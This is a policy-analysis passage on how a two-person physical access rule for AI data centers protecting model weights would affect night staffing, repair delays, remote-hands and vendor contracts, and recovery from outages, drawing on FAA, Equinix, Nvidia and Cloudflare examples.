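Some sites have reason to put a second person on the night shift even without a security rule. Miller advises pipeline operators to avoid leaving a controller alone between 2 and 6 a.m. If that controller becomes ill or too tired to work, the operator has to wake someone at home. A lone controller also finds it hard to take a break and has nobody to consult when something goes wrong. Miller accepts lone night work where the workload is demonstrably low and the operator manages fatigue.

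After a series of incidents in 2011 in which air traffic controllers fell asleep or stopped responding, the FAA added a second controller to the midnight shift at 30 facilities that had been running with one. This cost about $1.9 million a year, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Controller Scheduling Practices Can Impact Human Fatigue* (2013). That is around $63,000 per facility, not enough to pay for the 1.75 extra controllers the relief factor implies. The FAA mostly extended the hours of its existing controllers.

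A data center with a large day staff could similarly move technicians to nights, at least for a while. A site with only four or five technicians could not, because moving one would leave a gap in the day. The FAA also had trouble justifying the expense. Most of the 30 facilities were very quiet at night, and the FAA estimated that closing them for those hours could save up to $11 million a year. PBS reported that the FAA later allowed single-controller night shifts again in some circumstances.

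A second controller also makes it easier to rest. The FAA allows breaks of up to two and a half hours on the midnight shift, and one controller can work while the other rests. Two technicians can take turns resting between repairs but not during them, since both must be in the room. If the cluster needs three to seven repairs in a night and each takes three hours, a single pair would have little time to rest.

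Shift length affects fatigue more than it affects headcount. Weinschenk (2024), in *Long shifts in data centers*, cites a Finnish review in which the risk of injury was 15% higher on 10-hour shifts than on 8-hour shifts, and 38% higher on 12-hour shifts. Shifts of 8 to 10 hours are the most common in data centers, though many employees prefer 12 because they get longer blocks of time off. Several European countries limit night shifts to 8 or 10 hours as standard and allow 12 only with compensating time off. An operator with sites inside and outside Europe may therefore be unable to use one roster for all of them.

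Sickness also disrupts a roster of pairs more than a roster of single workers. If employees take all of Miller's 14 sick days, they miss about 6% of the days they would otherwise work. With exactly two people on each shift, one or both would be missing on about one shift in eight, and nobody could enter the protected rooms until a replacement arrived. The relief factor includes enough hours over the year to cover these absences, but someone still has to stay on from the previous shift or come in on a day off. Weinschenk reports that relief shifts of this kind are a common source of human error.

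### On call instead of on site

The cheapest way to cover the night is to keep one technician on site and a second on call at home. The site then pays the second technician only for time worked when something breaks, plus any on-call pay. Five employees could rotate, each taking one week in five on call.

Every night repair must then wait for the second person to travel to the site. Oracle requires technicians at its data center in Abilene, Texas, to live within 50 miles, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. A technician driving 50 miles at 50 miles an hour would take an hour to arrive, plus the time needed to wake up and dress. Someone elsewhere on the campus could be there in minutes. An hour's wait may be tolerable when a single node fails, but it may be too long for a leak. Van Loo warns that emergencies can grow quickly while an operator is on the way.

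Calling in a technician at night instead of staffing a night post can also leave the site short a worker the next day. Miller holds operators responsible for giving shift workers the chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours between shifts, so a technician who comes in at 3 a.m. and leaves at 6 can't start a day shift at 8.

On-call cover therefore suits small sites better than large ones. At IBM's rates, a cluster of 63 nodes, the size of Lablup's, would have one to three crashed nodes a month. About a third would crash during an eight-hour night shift, so the on-call technician would have to come in between once a month and once every ten weeks. The cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need three to seven repairs every night, so the site might as well have that technician on shift. A large site could still keep one pair on site and another on call at home for nights with unusually many repairs.

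### How many people do AI sites employ?

Published figures for AI sites give total jobs, not technicians per shift. The best-documented is the Abilene site, which Oracle equips and OpenAI uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the site has eight buildings with 824 megawatts of power for computing.

Job figures for Abilene vary widely. The developers guaranteed the city 57 jobs, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported, while the local development agency expected 100 from the first phase alone. Pitcock (2026), making Oracle's case for the local benefits of its data centers in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, writes that the company's AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people as they grow. Across the whole site, the guarantee comes to 0.07 jobs per megawatt and Oracle's figure to 1.2. The agency's estimate is about 0.5 jobs per megawatt for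 the first phase, which has two buildings and 206 megawatts. All of these totals include guards, mechanics and other staff as well as server technicians.

If a fifth of the jobs belonged to server technicians on rotating shifts, which is a guess, each Abilene building would have about five technicians at any hour based on Oracle's figure, or about two based on the development agency's. Either number would provide one pair per building without new hires, but under a per-task rule, two technicians could handle only one repair at a time. If the share were a tenth, the development agency's figure would imply only one technician per building.

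Data Center Dynamics counted at least 35 advertised technician jobs at Abilene while the site was under construction, and several more for night technicians. Even if all 35 hires worked rotating shifts, they could keep fewer than seven posts across the campus filled day and night.

Epoch AI's estimate implies roughly 50,000 GPUs in each of the two buildings, so the first phase is also about the size of the cluster in the examples. Adding one round-the-clock post in each building would take 10 or 11 employees in total, about a tenth of the 100 jobs expected there. In the most demanding example, the rule adds 26 employees, which would increase the workforce by about a quarter.

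Staffing also varies by type of operator. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) puts employment per square foot more than ten times higher at colocation companies, which rent space to customers, than at companies such as Amazon and Google that build for their own use. Some of the difference is sales and customer support staff, who can't serve as the second person in a server hall at night. Even so, companies that run their own very large halls probably have fewer people to spare for a second post.

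### Finding the extra people

Operators would be hiring in a tight labor market. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), conducted in April and May 2026, found that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. Operators reported the widest skills gaps among electrical and junior operations staff, at 38% each.

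Junior operations staff, who would probably fill many of the new posts, are also the most likely to leave. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), 64% of owners and operators had lost employees in the previous 12 months, and 57% named junior and mid-level operations among the roles with the highest turnover. Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) reports that about half of companies that rent out data center space said departing employees had typically stayed two years or less, compared with 29% of companies that run data centers for their own use. Companies that run their own data centers more often lose experienced staff, many of them probably to retirement, as Weinschenk's *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (2025) suggests.

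The usual ways of coping with a staff shortage work less well under a two-person rule. Uptime Institute (2024) found that nearly a third of operators frequently extend shifts by two hours or more, and that operators increasingly rely on contractors. Longer shifts make both members of a pair more tired, and contractors can't serve as the second person unless they have clearance.

Vacancies also raise the number of jobs a site must fund. Liebert and Miller point out that relief factors often leave out the time it takes to fill a vacancy, and vetting makes that time longer. If a fifth of the technicians left each year and hiring, vetting and training each replacement took six months, every job would be empty a tenth of the time, and two posts would need almost 12 jobs instead of 10.5. A site with only 11 funded jobs and two vacancies would have nine people working 17% overtime.

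## How much computing is lost while a repair waits for a second person?

A large cluster with spare machines would lose almost no computing. If every node repair waited an extra hour for a second person, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have three to seven more GPUs out of service at any moment. The loss is small because software usually moves the work to other machines within minutes instead of waiting for the repair. Delays waste much more computing when the cluster has no spare machines, or when one fault idles dozens of GPUs.

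### The stages of a repair

The time to repair has seven stages, and the rule directly lengthens two or three of them.

| Stage | What happens | Effect of a two-person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software notices a fault and takes the node out of use | None |
| Diagnosis | Tests identify the part to reseat or replace | None |
| Dispatch | The site opens a ticket, finds the part and assigns a technician | None |
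| Assembling the pair | A second authorized person becomes free or travels to the site | New stage, from minutes to hours |
| Entry | The technicians badge in and pass through the vestibule | Slightly longer |
| Work | The technicians carry out the repair | Longer if both must leave for breaks |
| Testing | Software checks the node before it returns to service | None, unless the node fails and needs another visit |

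*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that traces communication between GPUs. It detected anomalies within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identified the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in 60%. Without such a tool, finding a single fault can take hours. In one earlier case, a defective GPU left every machine waiting until the job timed out after 10 minutes, and engineers reproduced the problem only by running a test model for more than six hours.

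Testing often takes longer than the work at the rack. At Google, according to *HardwareDx*, a machine that goes offline first runs stress tests for many hours. Software then picks the part most likely to be at fault from more than 100 replaceable parts, a technician carries out the prescribed repair, and the machine repeats the tests. If a processor seems faulty, the technician first reseats it (removes and reconnects it), then replaces it if the tests still fail, and finally replaces the motherboard. One failure can therefore require three visits, each by two people. The AI company Reflection runs a further test of 2 to 2.5 hours on every repaired node, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

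The longest part of a repair is probably the wait for parts and vendors. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft paper on training with newly introduced accelerators, reports that detection and validation together took 56 hours per node in March 2025 and 5 hours in August. Those totals exclude physical repair, which depended mainly on outside servicing schedules, because they were calculated as if a replacement machine were available immediately. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) assume in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that a hardware repair takes three to five days, and say this may be too low. Waiting an extra hour for a second person would lengthen a three-day repair by 1.4%.

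Much of the wait for a second person can also overlap with diagnostic tests. If the site calls that person as soon as software takes the node out of use, they will often arrive before the tests finish. The rule delays the repair only if the diagnosis, the part and the first technician are all ready before the second person arrives.

A site that hires a second person for every technician on duty can work on as many repairs at once as before. Delays come mainly from pairing existing technicians. Suppose two technicians handle eight repairs a day, which take an hour each on average. If failures arrive at random and repair times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes when the technicians work separately and 30 minutes when they work as a pair.

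### Why the job seldom waits for the repair

Most large training jobs have spare machines. In the usual arrangement, described in *AIReSim*, a simulator of cluster failures (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a job that needs 4,096 servers might start with 16 extra ones. These warm standbys can replace failed servers without a new round of allocation. When they run out, the scheduler draws on idle servers, then on servers running other work. The job stalls only if all of these run out. Operators limit spares because idle servers use power without doing useful work. On Microsoft's cluster, users kept about 3% of capacity in reserve.

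Even with a spare ready, the job usually has to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Every GPU stops during the restart, which takes up to 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues. With a failure every 18 minutes, the job would train only 44% of the time.

Their fault-tolerant method confines most of the interruption to one part of the cluster. They tested it on about 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 groups called replicas. Each replica holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After every training step, the replicas exchange gradients, which are the adjustments to the weights that each has calculated. A failure then leads to the following steps:

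1. The healthy replicas detect the failure through a 60-second timeout, drop the affected replica from the exchange and continue training.
2. The affected replica receives a replacement server and restarts.
3. It copies the latest state from a healthy replica while the others train the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero for that step, so that the exchange brings all 12 replicas back to the same weights.

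In each 18-minute cycle, the whole cluster stalls for about 3 minutes instead of 10, then runs for 7 minutes with 11 of its 12 replicas and for 8 minutes with all 12. This raises effective training time to 80%. Nobody has to enter the server room for any of these steps.

Software can also keep a model available after a failure. Li and colleagues describe ReviveMoE, a Huawei system for models that contain many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. When a chip fails, the system moves that chip's requests to other chips, keeps the text generated so far, and redirects tokens to copies of the lost experts. In a test on 80 Huawei chips, service resumed in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

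If no copy of an expert exists, ReviveMoE can reload it from disk onto another chip, which still takes 37% less time than a restart. It can also keep the model running without the missing experts. Losing one expert in 32 lowered the model's average score on a set of standard tests from 0.683 to between 0.679 and 0.681. The design allows for a failed chip that never returns, so a slow repair reduces capacity but doesn't interrupt service. But it handles only single-chip failures, not the loss of a whole node.

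When a node fails, Reflection's system restarts the affected serving processes on healthy nodes. In one large training run that used most of its machines to generate text, automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. About 16% of failures hit the machines updating the weights, and these failures required restarting the whole job.

### How many nodes are out of service?

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of nodes out of service:

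**average nodes out of service = failures per hour × hours to repair**

The law holds for long-run averages whatever the pattern of failures, as long as repairs keep up with them. The 100,000-GPU cluster has 8 to 21 node failures a day, or 0.33 to 0.88 an hour. Adding an hour to every repair therefore keeps another 0.3 to 0.9 nodes out of service on average.

| Delay | Average extra hours per repair | Extra nodes out | Extra GPUs out |
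|---|---|---|---|
| Every repair waits one hour | 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 3 to 7 |
| No repairs during an eight-hour night shift | 1.3 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 4 to 9 |
| Repairs only during one eight-hour day shift | 5.3 | 1.8 to 4.7 | 14 to 37 |
| Every repair waits 12 hours | 12 | 4 to 10.5 | 32 to 84 |

Even a 12-hour delay to every repair would reduce capacity by less than 0.1%. Operators of a large cluster with enough spares could leave nodes that fail overnight until morning and lose fewer than ten GPUs on average. The day shift would need more pairs to clear the backlog, and these figures exclude delays from any queue that forms when that shift starts. But the site would not need a pair at night just to repair single nodes.

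The delays also add few nodes compared with the number already waiting for repair. If repairs take three to five days, 24 to 105 nodes are out of service at any time, or 0.2 to 0.8% of the cluster. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that GPU nodes on Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, were available 99.5% of the time. On average, 0.5% were therefore out of service, which is within the estimated range.

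Having too few pairs would take far more capacity offline than waiting for one. If the cluster needs 21 three-hour repairs a day and has a single pair on each shift, the pairs can finish only seven of them. The backlog grows by 14 nodes a day and reaches 140 nodes, or 1.1% of the cluster, after ten days. It keeps growing until the site adds staff or failures become rarer.

### When a delay idles more than one node

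At IBM's crash rates, a 60-node cluster would have 1.2 to 3 node crashes a month. If the cluster has no spares and its training job needs every node, a one-hour delay to each repair would idle the cluster for 0.2 to 0.4% of the time, and a 12-hour delay for 2 to 5%.

Having a few spare nodes may not prevent this loss. Lablup's 63-node cluster ran jobs on 60 nodes and had three spares, but operators often kept nodes they suspected of being slow in those places. In one case, replacement hardware lacked a valid software license, and automatic restarts failed for hours because the job could not get 60 nodes. Manual recovery took from almost no time to 53 hours, and the long delays followed failures at night or on weekends. If such a recovery needed work in a protected room, a two-person rule would require a second person at times when it was already hard to find one.

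Large clusters can run out of spares too. With no spare to replace a failed node, Meta's method could leave a whole replica of 8,192 GPUs idle. Each hour of delay would lose as much computing as delaying 1,024 ordinary node repairs by an hour each. To prevent this, an operator could add about one spare node for each extra hour of expected repair time.

**Rack-scale systems.** Newer systems connect a whole rack of GPUs so closely that a job can use them almost as one machine. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, plus nine switch trays. Each GPU is linked to every switch chip, so a faulty switch tray affects all 72 GPUs.

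A single failed GPU can also idle many others if the job splits each layer of the model across the rack. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that, with groups of 64 GPUs, a 32,000-GPU cluster drops to 94% of usable capacity when 0.1% of its GPUs are out of service. In their simulation, which used the failure rate from Llama 3's training, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were out of service 81% of the time. Keeping such a job at full size would take about 2,500 spare GPUs.

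If each of the 8 to 21 daily faults idled a 72-GPU rack, a one-hour delay would keep an average of 24 to 63 GPUs out of service at any time. A 12-hour delay would raise that to 288 to 756, or 0.3 to 0.8% of the cluster, exceeding the 0.1% limit. Software can avoid most of this loss. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group continue with, for example, 62 of its 64 GPUs and a smaller share of the work. In their simulations, this limited the slowdown in training to 3% even with many failures, and to less than 1% if the rack could give the remaining GPUs extra power.

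A single network switch or cooling unit may serve many servers. If each of the large cluster's roughly two switch failures a month cut off 512 GPUs, delaying both repairs by an hour would lose about 1,000 GPU-hours. Delaying every node repair by an hour would lose 1,900 to 5,000 GPU-hours a month, so the switches would add substantially to the total even though they rarely fail. Alibaba avoids this problem by connecting each server to two switches, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

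The failure of a cooling unit that serves ten 72-GPU racks could idle 720 GPUs, the same number as in 90 ordinary eight-GPU nodes. A site without backup cooling units has good reason to keep two people within a few minutes' reach, even if ordinary node repairs can wait until morning.

Failure rates can be much higher during a new system's first months. Microsoft's cluster initially had 5.5 disruptions a day on about 1,600 accelerators, equivalent to 345 a day at 100,000. If a quarter of these needed hands-on repair, the site would have 86 repairs a day, four times the worst case used here. Even if each repair took only an hour, the work would keep five pairs busy around the clock.

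Such bursts usually subside as engineers learn to fix or avoid the new faults. Microsoft's longest uninterrupted run of a large job rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of Meta's new AMD GPUs has more than halved from its peak. Meta also tests new servers for faulty computation before it adds them to the training pool. If an operator runs these tests before loading any weights into the hall, technicians can make many of the early repairs without a two-person rule.

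### Repairs that already take two people

Some work already requires a second person for safety, so the rule less than doubles the labor. Nvidia lists its eight-GPU DGX H100 server at about 130 kg and the newer DGX B200 at about 142 kg. NIOSH, the US workplace-safety research institute, recommends that one person lift no more than 23 kg even under ideal conditions. Removing a whole server therefore requires a mechanical lift and usually at least two people, but one technician can normally replace a cable, optical transceiver, fan or power supply.

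Electrical rules require a second person less often. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, requires "at least two employees" to be present for certain work near parts energized at more than 600 volts. This rule, section 1910.269, covers electric utilities and equivalent installations at industrial sites, with exceptions for tasks such as routine switching. In a data center, it is most relevant to the high-voltage equipment that feeds the building, which is usually outside the server rooms. OSHA's general rules for lower voltages require workers to be qualified and, in most cases, to disconnect the power first, but they don't set a minimum number of people.

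A two-person rule adds no labor or waiting to a job that already takes two technicians, if both are authorized and stay for the whole visit. A helper who comes in only to help lift equipment would have to stay longer, and an unauthorized helper might not count as the second person. If a fifth of hands-on repair time already involved two authorized people, the rule would increase total repair labor by 67% instead of 100%.

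## What would the rule change in remote-hands and vendor repair contracts?

At published US rates, having the data center supply a second person for a one-hour night repair would cost about $200 to $900. Finding an escort in time would be harder than paying for one, because current contracts seldom promise escorts at short notice. In a rented hall, the people who enter may work for a different company from the one whose model weights are inside.

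### How customers buy outside labor today

A customer orders remote hands by opening a ticket. The data center then charges by the hour or deducts the time from the customer's prepaid hours. With field service, a machine's manufacturer sends its own engineer under a warranty or support contract.

STACK (2025), an American data center company, charges $250 an hour for remote hands during the day and $375 at other times. QTS charges $200 at its US sites, or $180 with a subscription, and Flexential's *Remote Hands service* costs $220. The *Remote Hands* page for 165 Halsey Street, a building in Newark, New Jersey, lists a four-hour minimum overnight and on weekends. LINX, an internet exchange, lists per-engineer rates on its *Remote Hands* page for work in other companies' London buildings, including those of Equinix and Interxion, a Digital Realty brand.

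| Provider | Hourly rate | Billing unit or minimum | One-hour job at 3 a.m., one person | Same job, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTS | $200 | 15 minutes | $200 | $400 |
| Flexential | $220 | 1 hour | $220 | $440 |
| STACK | $250 by day, $375 otherwise | 15 minutes | $375 | $750 |
| 165 Halsey Street | $150 by day, $225 otherwise | 4 hours overnight | $900 | $1,800 |
| LINX, Interxion sites | £125 | 1 hour | £125 | £250 |
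| LINX, Equinix sites | £220 | 30 minutes | £220 | £440 |

The last column assumes that the provider charges for each person, as Equinix does. According to its *Pricing and Invoices*, Equinix normally sends one technician and bills for the time of any others.

For a small site, these sums are minor. The operator of a 63-node cluster with one to three one-hour repairs a month would pay $220 to $660 a month for a second person at Flexential's rate. Large customers can buy hours in bulk, and Equinix's *Support Plan Packages* offers 15 to 40% off monthly blocks. In the 100,000-GPU example, a second person for 8 to 21 one-hour repairs a day would need 240 to 630 hours a month, enough for a discount of 35 or 40%. But unused hours expire within a month or two, so a customer that buys enough for a month with many repairs wastes money when there are fewer.

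Response times are slower than a customer might expect from the prices. Equinix's *Turnaround Times* gives a target of 36 hours at sites that operate around the clock. Customers can pay for faster service, but they must request it at least two hours ahead and Equinix has to agree. Flexential schedules the most urgent requests immediately if staff are available. For less urgent ones, it promises only to acknowledge the ticket within four hours, and it wants two weeks' notice of any job longer than an hour. A three-hour GPU repair doesn't fit that service well, whether it takes one person or two.

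Equinix already sells what it calls a two-person rule. Customers can place a custom order for a private space to open only when two people with access present their credentials within a set time. The setup controls only the door, and the customer still has to find the second person.

Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) let customers replace parts they can remove without opening the server's case, but opening the case to make a repair voids the support contract. In some regions, Nvidia's *Value Add Support Services* include an engineer on site within four hours of the end of diagnostic tests. According to Nvidia's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide*, the company sends the engineer only once the customer has the replacement part. Dell sends people only after it has isolated the problem.

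Many vendor visits probably happen during the day already. Nvidia promises premium support customers a first reply within four *business* hours if they can work around the fault, which is usually possible in a cluster with spare nodes. Most visiting engineers would then arrive on the day shift, when a second authorized person is easiest to find.

### One part replacement at night

Suppose a developer rents space for its own DGX servers and has no staff there at night. It has no spare nodes, so a single failure stops its training job. At 9 p.m. a part inside one server fails. The developer has Nvidia's four-hour service and a spare part on site, and the data center charges STACK's rates. Today the repair could go as follows:

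1. The developer reports a severe fault, and Nvidia replies within two hours, by 11 p.m.
2. Remote diagnostic tests finish at midnight, which starts the four-hour clock.
3. The developer opens a remote-hands ticket for an escort. STACK's menu includes escorting and observing outside technicians.
4. The engineer arrives by 4 a.m. and works for an hour while STACK's technician watches.

The engineer may therefore arrive seven hours after the fault and still meet the four-hour target. The developer pays STACK $375 for the escort, and the support contract covers the engineer's travel and labor.

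Under the SL5 draft, STACK's technician would need a SenL-5 clearance to escort anyone. If a visitor doesn't count toward the two, as on the strict reading, two SenL-5 holders would have to accompany the engineer. STACK would charge $750 to supply both. The developer could instead supply them and pay STACK nothing, but it would need two of its own people on shift or on call.

If one of the two people required for entry came an hour late, the engineer would have to wait, probably at the developer's expense. Nvidia's terms require the customer to provide access for on-site visits, and they excuse Nvidia from delays beyond its reasonable control. Nvidia's response target is for when the engineer arrives, not when work starts.

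Escorts are also slower to book than engineers. Equinix's *Scheduling Options* excludes cage escorts from standard and expedited scheduling. The customer has to choose a free slot on a calendar or request another time, which Equinix reviews within six business hours. Flexential gives vendor escorts its lowest priority and may not acknowledge a request until the next business day. EdgeConneX's *Professional On-Site Assistance* (2023) offers a four-hour response for non-technical help, but only during weekday business hours. Equinix staff will walk a visitor to a cage and unlock it for free, but the free service doesn't include watching the work.

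A customer that needs two-person entry at night would therefore have to negotiate an escort response time that matches the engineer's, or it would pay extra for a fast engineer who then has to wait for the escorts.

### Keeping vendors out or escorting them in

The two proposals differ on whether a vendor's engineer may enter. RAND would bar third parties at SL4 and above, while Thiergart and colleagues would admit vendors under escort.

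A ban puts fewer people in the room than a strict escort rule. For a three-hour repair, the labor is:

| Arrangement | People in the room | Operator's labor | Vendor's labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One escort, no two-person rule | 2 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| SL5 draft, engineer counts as one of the two | 2 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| SL5 draft, engineer doesn't count | 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| RAND's ban, two employees do the repair | 2 | 6 hours | None |

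If the engineer doesn't count, the operator supplies two people either way. It may as well send two who can do the repair themselves.

Many operators' technicians can't do these repairs themselves or aren't allowed to. IBM usually left the vendor to replace failed GPU boards. An operator that did such work on its own DGX servers would lose its support contract unless Nvidia accepted its technicians as authorized representatives, who are allowed to make repairs under the terms. A buyer of thousands of servers could probably negotiate that authorization, but a small customer might not be able to.

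Both proposals would also complicate remote diagnosis. Nvidia's terms oblige customers to provide remote access to their servers where Nvidia reasonably requires it. The SL5 draft's network has no outside connections, so the operator's staff or an engineer on site would have to run tests that a vendor now runs from its own office. RAND's SL5 puts security ahead of availability and forbids staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault.

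Failed parts also have to leave the room, and some may hold data. Nvidia charges customers for a replacement unless they hand over the old part within ten days. It sells a separate service that lets customers keep parts that might contain sensitive data. An operator that protects model weights would probably need this service, at least for drives.

### Who could do the repairs instead

An operator that wants to avoid three-person visits has four main options.

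Two cleared in-house technicians can make the repair under either proposal. Between repairs, they can do inspections and other work, which a visiting engineer can't. The operator has to train them and agree with the manufacturer on how their repairs affect the warranty.

The manufacturer could station resident engineers at the site and have them cleared. The SL5 draft would then treat them as authorized people, so two of them could work without an escort, or one could work with an employee. RAND's ban would presumably still exclude them. Clearance also limits second jobs and what engineers can do after leaving, so the manufacturer would have to find people willing to accept those limits. Filling two posts around the clock takes 10 or 11 people, so resident engineers make sense only where there is enough work to keep them busy. Nvidia warns that setting up new on-site service can take up to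 eight weeks, and vetting could add to that.

The data center could assign a dedicated crew of its own technicians to one customer's hall. Ordinary remote-hands staff serve many customers, so clearing the whole staff would mean vetting people who seldom enter the protected rooms. With a dedicated crew, fewer people need clearance, but the customer pays for the crew's idle hours as well as its repairs.

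**Repair outside the room.** Two authorized people could swap the broken node for a spare and take it to a workshop, where one engineer could repair it without a two-person rule. If the swap takes an hour, it uses two hours of labor, plus the repair itself:

**labor for a repair outside = 2 + repair time**

A three-hour repair done outside the protected room takes 5 hours of labor, compared with 6 for two technicians inside and 9 for an engineer with two escorts. Moving the work outside saves labor over two technicians if the repair takes more than two hours, and over an escorted engineer if it takes more than one. Removing a whole eight-GPU server usually takes two people even without the rule. Working outside also lets the operator use a vendor's engineer who never enters the protected room, which should satisfy even RAND's ban.

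The operator needs spare nodes for this. It must remove or erase any drive that holds weights before a node leaves, and check the node for tampering before it goes back in. That check could use up the hour of labor saved on a three-hour repair, but not the four hours saved by avoiding an escorted visit.

### Two people from one contractor

The SL5 draft requires two authorized individuals but does not specify who may employ them, so two employees of one contractor would satisfy the wording of PE-2(3). It is less clear whether they would be independent enough to serve the rule's purpose. One manager could assign both to the same shift and instruct them, and a foreign intelligence service that had infiltrated the contractor might be able to place two people instead of one.

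Two employees of the AI developer also share an employer, so a shared employer can't by itself disqualify a pair. It probably matters more who vets the two people and who pairs them. If the developer does both, a corrupt manager at the contractor can't easily put two accomplices in the same room. NIST's guidance on dual authorization, which the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and the same reasoning applies to a server room. Crew rosters tend to hinder rotation because they can keep the same people together for months.

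A stricter operator could require the two people to come from different companies. The number of posts would stay the same, but each company would need about 5.25 employees to fill its post and would round up to six, for a total of 12 instead of the 11 a single company would need. Neither company could cover the other's absences, so the hall would be closed to repairs more often.

### Halls that the AI developer rents

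An AI developer that rents a hall from a cloud company may employ nobody who enters it. At Abilene, for example, Oracle, not OpenAI, recruits the technicians. The cloud company may rent the building from a landlord, buy repairs from a manufacturer and hire a contractor for the cooling. In some countries Nvidia provides its services through an agent, which adds another company.

RAND's ban is hard to apply here, because the cloud company's technicians could count as third parties. If they do, the developer must send in its own technicians or give up on SL4 in rented halls. RAND probably didn't intend that, since its SL3 measures, which SL4 retains, include requirements for weights stored with a cloud provider. But from SL3 upward, RAND wants the AI company or a high-end security firm to handle physical security, not the building's owner.

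The SL5 draft requires prime contractors to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors by contract, and it calls for checks on suppliers up to four or five companies removed. Under a two-person rule, a cooling mechanic's employer would therefore have to accept terms written by a developer it has never dealt with.

The developer also doesn't control the repair contract. In a rented hall, the cloud company normally buys the machines, so Nvidia's terms are with the cloud company. Only the cloud company can ask Nvidia to accept in-house repairs or provide cleared engineers, and it has little reason to do so for one tenant unless the tenant pays.

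A lease with a two-person rule would have to state how many authorized people the cloud company keeps on each shift and how quickly two of them must reach the hall. It should also give the developer the right to reject individual technicians. The hardest term to agree on may be who bears the loss while a broken machine waits for a second person. A landlord would probably want terms like those Equinix publishes, under which a customer that replaces Equinix's access system with its own becomes responsible for all access to its cage and for the results of any delay. A cloud company could reasonably ask to exclude such delays from its availability guarantee.

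Equinix also keeps the right to enter the cage in an emergency, even when the customer runs the locks. A customer that only adds a card reader alongside Equinix's system must give Equinix two cards. A developer that wanted its rule to cover those entries would need the landlord to agree to send two cleared people, or would have to accept that one uncleared person might go in alone.

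## How would a site recover from a major outage under the rule?

With a small night crew, a two-person rule could add hours to the recovery from a major outage. If ten protected rooms each need an hour of hands-on work and four people are on shift, recovery could take five hours with people working in pairs, instead of three with people working alone. A single broken node can wait because the rest of the cluster keeps running. In a major outage, many rooms need people at once, and the whole cluster may be idle until the last room is working. The failure may also disable the tools engineers normally use to fix machines remotely.

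Engineers can fix some long outages without entering the server rooms. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes almost six hours of slow and failed requests to its Azure OpenAI service in Sweden on September 29, 2026. A software update had emptied a cache, and the resulting surge in traffic made servers fail their health checks and restart repeatedly. Engineers ended the outage by changing the health check, and Microsoft records no work on site.

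Under the SL5 draft, even a software fix like this could require two people. An on-call engineer couldn't log in to the isolated network from home and would have to travel to a protected office, where the two-person rule also applies.

### Outages that needed people on site

Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021 is the clearest case of access security slowing a recovery. It began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. The engineering account by Facebook (2021), now Meta, gives this sequence:

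1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check capacity on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centers, disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.
2. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centers. They automatically withdrew their own routes from the internet. This also broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages.
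3. The normal network connection and the separate emergency connection were both down, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centers.
4. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to modify even for someone standing in front of it. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time.
5. Engineers restored the backbone and then brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes.

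Facebook doesn't say how much time the access procedures added, and it doesn't mention a two-person rule. Its account supports the general point that strict entry controls can prolong an outage, but it gives no basis for estimating how much time requiring a second person would add.

An outage in Oregon two years later shows how few people may be on site when the power fails. Prince (2023), in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, describes the failure, which hit a building that the internet company Cloudflare rented from Flexential. At about 4:40 a.m. local time on November 2, 2023, an electrical fault cut off the remaining utility supply and shut down all ten generators. The backup batteries should have lasted about ten minutes but began to fail after four.

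Someone had to restart the generators by hand. Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that the door access system had no battery backup, and that the night shift consisted of security staff and one technician a week into the job. The generators came back 68 minutes after the fault. Prince does not mention any wait for a second person. If a two-person rule had covered the generators, the technician would have needed an authorized guard to enter, at a time when the failed doors also needed guarding.

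After the power came back, Flexential had to replace faulty circuit breakers, and Cloudflare's staff then started the network equipment by hand. They spent three hours rebuilding the servers that configure all the others. Each remaining server took ten minutes to two hours to rebuild, although staff could rebuild many at once. A recovery like this could require several long visits to the same room.

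Microsoft was short of staff at its Sydney campus on August 30, 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* reports that a lightning strike caused a voltage dip, after which staff had to restart 13 rooftop cooling units manually. By the time they reached the last five, the water inside was too hot for the units to restart, so Microsoft had to shut down equipment in two data halls.

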